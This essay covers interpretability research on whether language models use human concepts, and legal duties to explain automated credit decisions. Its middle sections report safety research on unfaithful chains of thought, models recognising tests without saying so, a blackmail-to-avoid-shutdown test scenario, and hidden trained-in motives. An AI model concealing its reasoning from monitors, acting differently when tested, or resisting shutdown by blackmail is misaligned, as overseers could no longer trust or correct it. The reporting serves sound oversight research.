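A more direct test is to give people and models the same task. Psychologists often show someone three objects and ask which is the odd one out. From enough of these choices, they can work out which properties people use to group things. For *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such choices, covering 1,854 objects, from language models, some of which could also process images. Sixty-six dimensions were enough to summarise the choices, and people could make sense of those dimensions. The objects clustered much as they do for people, although the match wasn't exact.

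In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a similar method on a network that processes photographs and found a bigger gap between machine and human concepts. The network grouped things mainly by appearance, whereas people relied more on what the things were. This contrast fits the idea that human text carries human categories, but it is only suggestive because the two teams studied different models.

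A person and a network can also make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who picks the hammer as the odd one out among an apple, a pear and a hammer may be thinking about food, plants or metal. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which distinction it uses.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews what researchers have found in neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Freiesleben is often sceptical, but he accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. He bases this partly on evidence from a method that combines a probe for a concept with an intervention to check whether the network's answers depend on that concept. Kim and colleagues used it in 2018 to show that one image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. People make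 both associations too, although the second is undesirable in a classifier.

His other reason is that engineers can adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data. That would be hard to explain if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. Such adaptation shows that the network has learned something general, though people may not use the same patterns.

### Patterns that people don't see

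Freiesleben imagines a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, or cues that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but ignored by people. Or it could use an accident of the dataset, such as the floor the shoes were photographed on. The texture is the interesting case because it works on new photographs even though people don't use it.

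Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks do rely on patterns of this kind. They began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. In a well-known case, a faint layer of noise that people can't see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the noise meant something:

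1. They took ordinary photographs in ten categories and picked a new category at random for each one.
2. They altered each photograph very slightly, until a trained network put it in the new category. A picture might still look exactly like a dog to a person while the network called it a cat.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", so that to a person the whole collection seemed to have the wrong labels.
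4. They trained a new network on nothing but these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs that no one had altered.

The new network classified about 63 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It could only have learned about cats from the pattern in the alterations, so that pattern must also occur in real photographs of cats.

It is less clear whether such patterns should be called concepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They concluded that the patterns are closer to shortcuts that suit one style of training. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could come to understand these patterns, but speculates that there are probably many more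 useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Florian Boge (2024) considers what this would mean for science. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him, and researchers now use his name for networks that succeed by using a misleading cue. Boge worries about the reverse case, in which a network succeeds because it has found something real for which no human has a concept. He opens with a remark by a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The staff member observed that AlphaFold had made predictions better but hadn't directly improved anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

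Boge thinks that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts in the full sense. The proxies are internal structures that sometimes function as a concept would but fail in ways that a real concept wouldn't. If he is right, a match between a network's "cat" and ours on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of what the network will do with unusual ones.

### Adding numbers on a dial

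Language models can be strange in another way, by doing a familiar task with an unfamiliar method. Pierucci and colleagues mention work by Engels and others, who found that some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use the circle for calculation. A model can find the day three days after Friday by moving three places around the circle to Monday.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar for ordinary numbers in three mid-sized language models. Each number lies on a sort of spiral, which combines several circles with a straight line that tracks the number's size. On a circle with *T* positions, the number *a* sits at the angle 360° × *a*/*T*, and the model's activations carry the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two numbers it has to add their angles, *α* and *β*, and a formula from school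 trigonometry gives the result:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

One way to add 27 and 15 is to place each number on a dial and add the angles. On a dial with ten positions, 27 sits at 7 (252°) and 15 sits at 5 (180°). The angles add up to 432°, or one full turn and 72°. That is position 2, so the answer ends in 2. On a dial with a hundred positions, the angles are 97.2° and 54°, which add up to 151.2°, or position 42. The larger dial would be enough if a model could read it perfectly, but its positions are only 3.6° apart. The smaller dial's positions are 36° apart, so it gives the last digit more reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark found dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions in language models, and intervened on the activations to check that the models were using them.

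On a ten-position dial, 0 and 10 are the same, as 0 and 6 were in Minsky's example of an arithmetic he thought useless. Yet a model can recover ordinary addition by combining several such dials with a line. This is consistent with Minsky's argument, because he expected minds to agree about what 27 + 15 is and didn't need them all to calculate it in the same way. But it means his argument offers only limited assurance to anyone who wants to follow a machine's working.

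Researchers did decode this method, and a good school pupil could understand it. But they knew exactly what addition is, so they could check whether their account of the method gave the right answers, and mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry centuries ago. Someone investigating how a model predicts which borrowers will default has no such answers to check against.

### Why the findings are not a census

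Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside models, including sentiment, place, grammatical number, refusal and deception. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we haven't seen extraterrestrials if the universe has so much room for them. A network has room for a huge variety of representations, yet nearly everything researchers find in it is familiar, largely because they look for familiar concepts.

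A model can have most of the human concepts researchers look for even if those concepts are a small share of what it uses. Suppose a model uses 1,000 distinctions, and researchers look for 200 human concepts and find 180. They have found 90 per cent of the concepts on their list, but only 18 per cent of the distinctions the model uses. They have learned nothing about the other 820, which might be familiar, strange or impossible to understand. Their results would be the same if the model used 100,000 distinctions.

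Most methods can measure only the first proportion, because they depend on people to supply the concepts. Network dissection, the method that identified the aeroplane detector in the network that sorted photographs of places, picks the best match from a fixed list of labels. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's point about scientific explanation, that the best hypothesis on a list may be false because the true one may not be on it. Researchers commonly judge even sparse autoencoders by whether people can label what the autoencoders find. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Concepts that a model carries over from human text may be easier to interpret than any it develops during post-training. If so, the evidence for their account would look stronger than it is.

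Some of the 180 matches may also be wrong. Freiesleben's two tests for a concept, which resemble Harding's, are that part of a network must be active when the concept applies and that altering this part must affect the predictions that depend on the concept. He finds that network dissection does poorly on both. The method compares the area of an image that activates a unit with the area that people labelled, and counts a match if the overlap is more than four per cent of the two areas combined. Even the best examples in the original paper had an overlap of only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units lowered performance on a category by only about 8 per cent on average, although the drop reached 50 per cent in one extreme case.

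Freiesleben concludes that single units in a neural network probably don't hold human concepts. He doesn't extend this conclusion to whole networks, which might spread a concept over many units, and he considers the evidence mixed on whether networks learn human concepts at all.

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they can pick up patterns that are spread out in this way, but a readable entry in the dictionary can fail the second test as well. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others on formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. Some dictionary entries correlated with a readable property of the input but had little causal effect on what the model computed. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the autoencoder. We may therefore learn something about the input text from a clearly named entry, but little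 about what the model did with that text. An entry that nobody can name may likewise be an artifact of the autoencoder rather than a strange concept.

Pierucci and his co-authors suggest first finding a pattern that reliably affects the model's behaviour, and only then asking what it means. If every attempt to label the pattern gave a weak or unstable answer, it would be a candidate for a concept with no human counterpart. That inference is hard to trust, because poor labelling would produce the same result.

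They also point to senses that people have few words for, such as smell. One neural network has learned a map of smells from the structure of molecules. The map preserves the similarities that people perceive, and it also predicts how receptors, nerve cells and whole animals respond in distantly related species. The network's distinctions seem to match those of people and other animals, even though many of these distinctions have no everyday name. A survey that counted only named concepts would underestimate the overlap between machine and human concepts.

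The evidence supports a wide overlap between machine and human concepts, especially in models that learned from human writing. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a model uses, so the evidence can't show how many fall outside that overlap. This limits what an auditor can infer from a good result. If she monitors a model's deception feature and it stays inactive, she has some evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone in the way characters in human stories do, but the model may be using other distinctions that she didn't know to look for.

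## What explanations in words leave out

An auditor who can't list a model's concepts might ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply will usually sound reasonable, but it may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer. A language model learns to write plausible explanations from the many that people have written, and nothing in that training checks its explanations against its own calculations.

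### Two ways to get 95

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They found two parallel paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

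When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method that schools teach: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Someone who believed that explanation would expect the wrong mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and couldn't get 105 from that mistake. A system that combines a rough total with a last digit could answer 105 if the rough total were ten too high. It could also be off by ten on a sum like 32 + 41, which involves no carrying.

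The model probably learned to add from seeing many sums, and learned to describe addition from seeing people describe it. These are separate skills, and training never required the model's description to match how it adds, so it would be odd to call its reply a lie.

### Why written working is evidence

Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, which makes it better evidence. A language model produces each token (a word or a piece of one) by passing its activations through a fixed number of layers. Some problems need more steps than the layers allow, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring chains of thought can be informative. The other is that models have trouble keeping information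 out of their chains, even when instructed to.

Pachocki adds a reason that depends on how developers train the model. OpenAI tries to reward a model's results without grading its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good.

Each token in a chain of thought comes from a full pass through the network, and the text doesn't record what happened during that pass. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's written calculations kept arriving at the correct answer, 24, but it kept giving 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. Whatever the cause, something other than the written working determined the output.

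Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent.

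These low figures come from a task where the model could use the hint without writing anything down, so they are a poor guide to problems that a model can't solve without written working. Other researchers instead measure monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain can predict or detect the behaviour they care about. A chain could omit most of the process and still be monitorable if it includes the part the monitor needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading chains for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs.

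Researchers from several competing laboratories, among them Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this opportunity "new and fragile". By September 2026 it had weakened. In a passage about the class of models that includes GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much has gone, but he did give three causes:

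- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without any written reasoning.

The last cause undermines Korbak's first reason for trusting the chain, because a problem that once needed written steps may stop needing them. A change in design could have the same effect. Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once, so it can compute more before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former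 OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Drawing conclusions from what a chain of thought doesn't mention is especially risky. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives Claude the means to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even if Claude declines to blackmail him and never mentions that it might be in a test, we can't be confident that it thought the situation was real, because it might have recognized the test without saying so.

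### Turning activations into text

To investigate such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skip the model's own account and translate its activations into text. Their natural language autoencoder uses three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy stays fixed. The researchers run ordinary text through it and record the activation at one point, in a middle or late layer.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this list of numbers in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages to describe it.
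3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. The researchers compare the two lists. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and they reward the verbalizer for text that leads to a small error.

Nobody has to tell the system what an activation means, which is fortunate, because nobody knows. The researchers score the result like this:

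score = 1 − (reconstruction error)/(error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means a perfect copy. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what guessing the average would give.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, since it had never been trained on activations in place of words. To prepare it for the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on those descriptions. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

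The autoencoder's text can be useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the text referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left untranslated, and they later found such examples.

The researchers also tested whether the text described something that affected the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's text at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited this text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and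 some of the lines were odd.

Anthropic used the same method to look for signs that Claude had recognised a test. The method found them in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested, and on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations. These percentages don't measure how strongly the model represented each situation as a test. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the text from any one point referred to a test, so a different number of samples would have given different rates. The method also found less awareness on the blackmail test than Claude had openly expressed. The comparison between tests and real use is more informative, and the rate also fell, as expected, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test questions more realistic.

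### Made-up details

Natural language autoencoders often get facts wrong. In the poem example, the explanation quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually at least related to the subject, and that broad themes were more reliable than details. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

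All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can read. An auditor wants to know about the model's internal processing, and she has nothing to check those claims against. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. For example, given an activation with traces of an email and a threat, it might fill in the rest of a familiar story.

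The researchers therefore treat the text as a source of ideas to test by other means. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. It showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and that they contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did.

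In a harder test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The autoencoder helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

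### What a good score proves

Pierucci and colleagues treat the reconstruction score as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. But the reconstructor is another copy of the model. A high score shows that this copy can recover the numbers from the text. It doesn't establish whether a person would learn the same thing from reading it.

In some early runs without the head start, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the later, readable text for hidden information by shuffling its points, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. If the information had been in the exact choice of words, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they lowered the score only slightly. The researchers see little evidence of a private code so far, but they think enough further training would probably produce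 one.

Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal that a familiar phrase stands for something unfamiliar. Suppose the arthropod program from earlier were a language model, and its label depended on the ratio between two spacings along the animal's outline. The verbalizer might output "eight legs" whenever that ratio was high, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "eight legs" back into the pattern for the ratio. A French translation would work just as well and the score would be excellent, but readers would wrongly think the label depended on the number of legs. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is a reasonable worry because the verbalizer was first trained on descriptions in ordinary English, which the researchers acknowledge introduced unknown biases.

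The score can also rise without the text becoming much more informative. On one test of whether a reader could classify the input correctly from the text, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent over its main training.

The missing 20 to 40 per cent may have several causes, so it would be just as wrong to treat it as a measure of untranslatable concepts. Scores were still rising slowly with more training, and the text was limited to about 500 tokens, so part of the gap may come from too little training or space. Some of it may be information that the model can't put into words. The researchers give the example of a model with a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it.

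### The words a model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of its processing a model can put into words. They used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, next or later. They averaged this over a thousand varied texts so that the direction reflects a general readiness to use the word rather than its role in one sentence. They could then compare any activation with these directions to find the words that match it best.

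Only a few of the directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations they can build from such a small set, usually no more than 25 directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

That small share has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model named rugby. They also split the model's patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of a pattern's variation, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they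 swapped the outside part.

These results are another reason to be careful with reconstruction scores, which measure how much of the variation in an activation an autoencoder reproduces. An autoencoder could reproduce 80 per cent of that variation and still lose a small part that determines what the model does.

The model can still do a great deal using activity outside the J-space. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model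 still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing.

Haiku may add using the same kind of routine, one it can run but not report. The J-space experiments don't show this, but they make the mismatch between Haiku's method and its explanation less surprising.

Researchers may still be able to describe what a model can't report. Claude's ability to continue a Spanish passage lies largely outside the J-space, yet people have written many books on Spanish grammar. We therefore shouldn't conclude that nine-tenths of a model consists of concepts beyond human understanding. The lens can't show that a model has a concept without a name, because in its basic form it returns only single tokens from the vocabulary. A nameless concept would appear as a few loosely related words or not at all.

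Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. It also invited comments from outside experts, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Explanations that need not reveal the process

In *Transparency versus explanation*, the sociologist Esposito (2021) argues that all this is too much to expect of an explanation. When a person explains a decision, we don't find out what her neurons did, and we don't need to. Esposito borrows Niklas Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". They restate a decision so that the listener can make sense of it and respond. She thinks a machine should do the same for each person who asks, and that its opacity doesn't matter as long as the listener gains some control over how to use the result.

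By that standard, Haiku gave a good explanation, because a pupil can follow the carrying method, check each step and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. An accurate account of the two paths would help her less.

Esposito's view is enough when the listener can check the reasons without relying on the model. A programmer who asks why her code crashes can look at the line the model points to, and it doesn't matter how the model found it. The view is also enough for teaching, or for telling someone which document is missing from an application. It is not enough when the explanation is supposed to be evidence about the model. A sensible-sounding reason for refusing doesn't show an auditor whether Claude refused to blackmail the engineer only because it recognised a test. A sensible-sounding explanation is also not enough for anyone who wants to predict a model's mistakes or find out whether it used a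 person's race.

Between these cases are decisions where people don't need to see the process but do need the reasons to hold when the facts change. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It starts with a simple score:

score = 1 (abnormal heart trace) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause other than the heart)

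A patient who scores 2 or more sees the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 and has to wait. Then her blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Her score rises to 2.5, so she sees the specialist, and any nurse can say why the decision changed.

The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends seeing the specialist and gives fluent reasons. A doctor asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result were different. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound like the nurse's, but the doctor can't tell from them what it would recommend if one fact changed, and so can't use them to check its next recommendation.

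If a chatbot gave a more definite explanation, such as that a normal troponin result would reverse its advice, staff could test the explanation without looking inside the model. They could change that one entry and see whether the advice reversed. An explanation that kept passing such tests would be a useful guide to the effects of those changes, even if the model had reached its answer in a quite different way. They would learn little from it about cases unlike the ones they had tried.

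Without such tests, a better explanation can do harm. In a reply published with Esposito's paper, Federico Cabitza argues that people use explanations to persuade. A system that gives good explanations is more convincing, so it misleads people more easily when it is wrong. Esposito agrees that users need to stay independent of the machine, but she doubts that they can in court. People challenge a ruling by offering another reasonable interpretation of its reasons. She thinks a machine's reasons only describe formal steps, so the losing party can look for an error in the steps but has no interpretation to dispute.

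## Legal duties to explain, tested against concepts without names

Whether or not Esposito is right about courts, people already have legal rights to information about automated decisions. Companies can meet many of the duties these rights create without knowing what concepts their systems use. They have difficulty mainly when they must give someone the reasons for a particular decision.

### What each duty requires

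A company can tell its customers that it uses AI without understanding the AI. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI for decisions that affect them. If an AI refuses an applicant a loan or a new account, the bank will also have to show her all the data behind the refusal and let her correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Most of the data that banks must show already has human names, such as income or date of birth, because people chose what to collect. An applicant can check that her income is right without knowing what the model does with it.

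Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The makers of these systems must document the data and tests they use. Article 13 also requires them to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits and overriding it.

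A bank could do much of this while treating the system as a black box. The Act's wording allows two readings of "interpret". It could mean knowing that about one in ten people with a certain score fail to repay, which doesn't require looking inside the system, or knowing why a particular person got that score, which does.

Article 86 is more demanding. It gives anyone seriously affected by such a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

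Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to these systems from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force that July and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably cannot apply until the rules defining those systems do.

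*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) calls information about how a system generally works "prospective" transparency, and an explanation of how it reached a particular decision "retrospective" transparency. Concepts without names mostly hinder retrospective transparency, which people often need in order to contest a decision. If a bank has an applicant's date of birth wrong, she can dispute it from the data alone. But to argue that the bank drew an unfair conclusion from correct data, she has to know what it concluded.

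### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that amounted to a right to an explanation.

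The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty, and CK went back to court.

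The new court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what it told her.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and easily understood form, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't meet this standard, and the agency couldn't refuse to explain because its system was complex. The judges thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but they left that to the Austrian court. The agency also couldn't refuse outright because of trade secrets. It had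 to show the secret material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see.

CK had these rights against the agency even though the phone company made the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU had held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it (summarised in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

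An explanation therefore has to be true to what the system did and short enough for an ordinary person to follow. If the agency had weighted a few facts equally, one sentence could be both accurate and easy to follow. For a network whose main feature has no name, there may be no such sentence. The formula would be accurate, but the CJEU has ruled it out as an explanation, and anything CK could follow might describe principles the network didn't apply. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, states that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how it used them. When the feature has no name, explaining how the data were used is the harder of the two.

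### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These must be the principal reasons and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

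The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that the duty held even if the lender couldn't identify the reasons. In 2023 the CFPB warned lenders not to pick an inaccurate reason from the agency's sample form or obscure the real reason with a vague one. Under this guidance, a lender couldn't use a model that relied on nameless features if that left the lender unable to state its reasons.

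The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and gives only general grounds, chiefly a wish to reduce the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations haven't changed, and that courts may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. Lenders have the same duty as before but less reason to fear the CFPB, which has said it won't prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance.

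Liput (2026), who runs a risk-management company, describes a new CFPB circular of May 2026 that restates the duty in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. His description matches the circular of May 2022 so closely that he may have the year wrong. His column is therefore weak evidence that the CFPB has changed its position.

### Reasons that make no sense

A lender can state its reason clearly and still leave the applicant confused. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, for example, a lender that refuses someone because of the age of her car must disclose that reason, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

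Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas focus on this problem in their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so numerous and entangled that people can't practically follow them, and nonintuitive if people can see the rules but can't make sense of the connections behind them. The arthropod program's ratio between two spacings was nonintuitive but not inscrutable.

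Selbst and Barocas think that laws on explanation mostly address inscrutability. They argue that a description of a rule helps us judge whether it is fair only because we bring our own sense of what ought to matter. We can see why missed payments would matter to a lender, but not why the age of a car would, and a more detailed description of the rule won't help. They propose instead that developers document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict and why, so that other people can judge those choices.

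### One refusal, four answers

Suppose Marta applies for a loan, and the bank's model scores her like this:

score = (income in thousands of euros) + (up to 10 points for past repayments) + 100*u*

Here *u* is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network calculates from two years of transactions in the applicant's account. It predicts defaults well, but nobody at the bank has found a description that fits it. Marta earns €30,000, has a perfect repayment record and a *u* of 0.56, so she scores 30 + 10 + 56 = 96. The pass mark is 100, so the bank turns her down.

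More than half of Marta's points come from *u*, which also accounts for her whole shortfall. One way to find the principal reasons, according to the official interpretation of Regulation B, is to compare an applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 26 points for income, 8 for repayments and 66 from *u*. Marta is 4 points ahead of them on income and 2 ahead on repayments, but 10 behind on *u*.

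The bank could try four kinds of answer:

| What the bank tells Marta | GDPR right to an explanation | US duty to give principal reasons | Other legal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest human label: "irregular spending" | Fails, because the bank didn't apply that principle | Fails, because the bank didn't score that factor | None |
| A counterfactual: "with income €4,000 higher you would have passed" | A national court might accept it | Fails, because income isn't the principal reason | None |
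| The full formula | Fails on its own, because she can't follow it | Fails, because it doesn't pick out any reasons | Lets a court or regulator check the calculation |
| Accuracy and error rates by group | Fails, because it doesn't explain her result | Fails for the same reason | Helps with the AI Act's instructions and some discrimination claims |

Suppose bank staff chose the label after looking through accounts with a low *u*, and found that it matched the feature in 800 accounts out of 1,000. Marta's account is one of the other 200, because her spending is regular. She sends the bank a year of statements showing this, but her score doesn't change. Her letter looks like any other refusal, so she has no way of knowing that the reason it gives is wrong. Giving "account history" as the reason would be accurate, but the 2023 circular warned against such vague reasons.

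Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people without explaining a system's internal workings. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for her to get another result. To find one, the bank looks for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to Marta but scores at least 100. If the bank changes only Marta's income, the imaginary applicant earns €34,000.

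That arithmetic is correct, but it suggests that Marta's income was the problem, even though she already earns more than the average person who only just passes. She would also have passed with a *u* of 0.60, but the bank mentioned income because, unlike *u*, it has a name.

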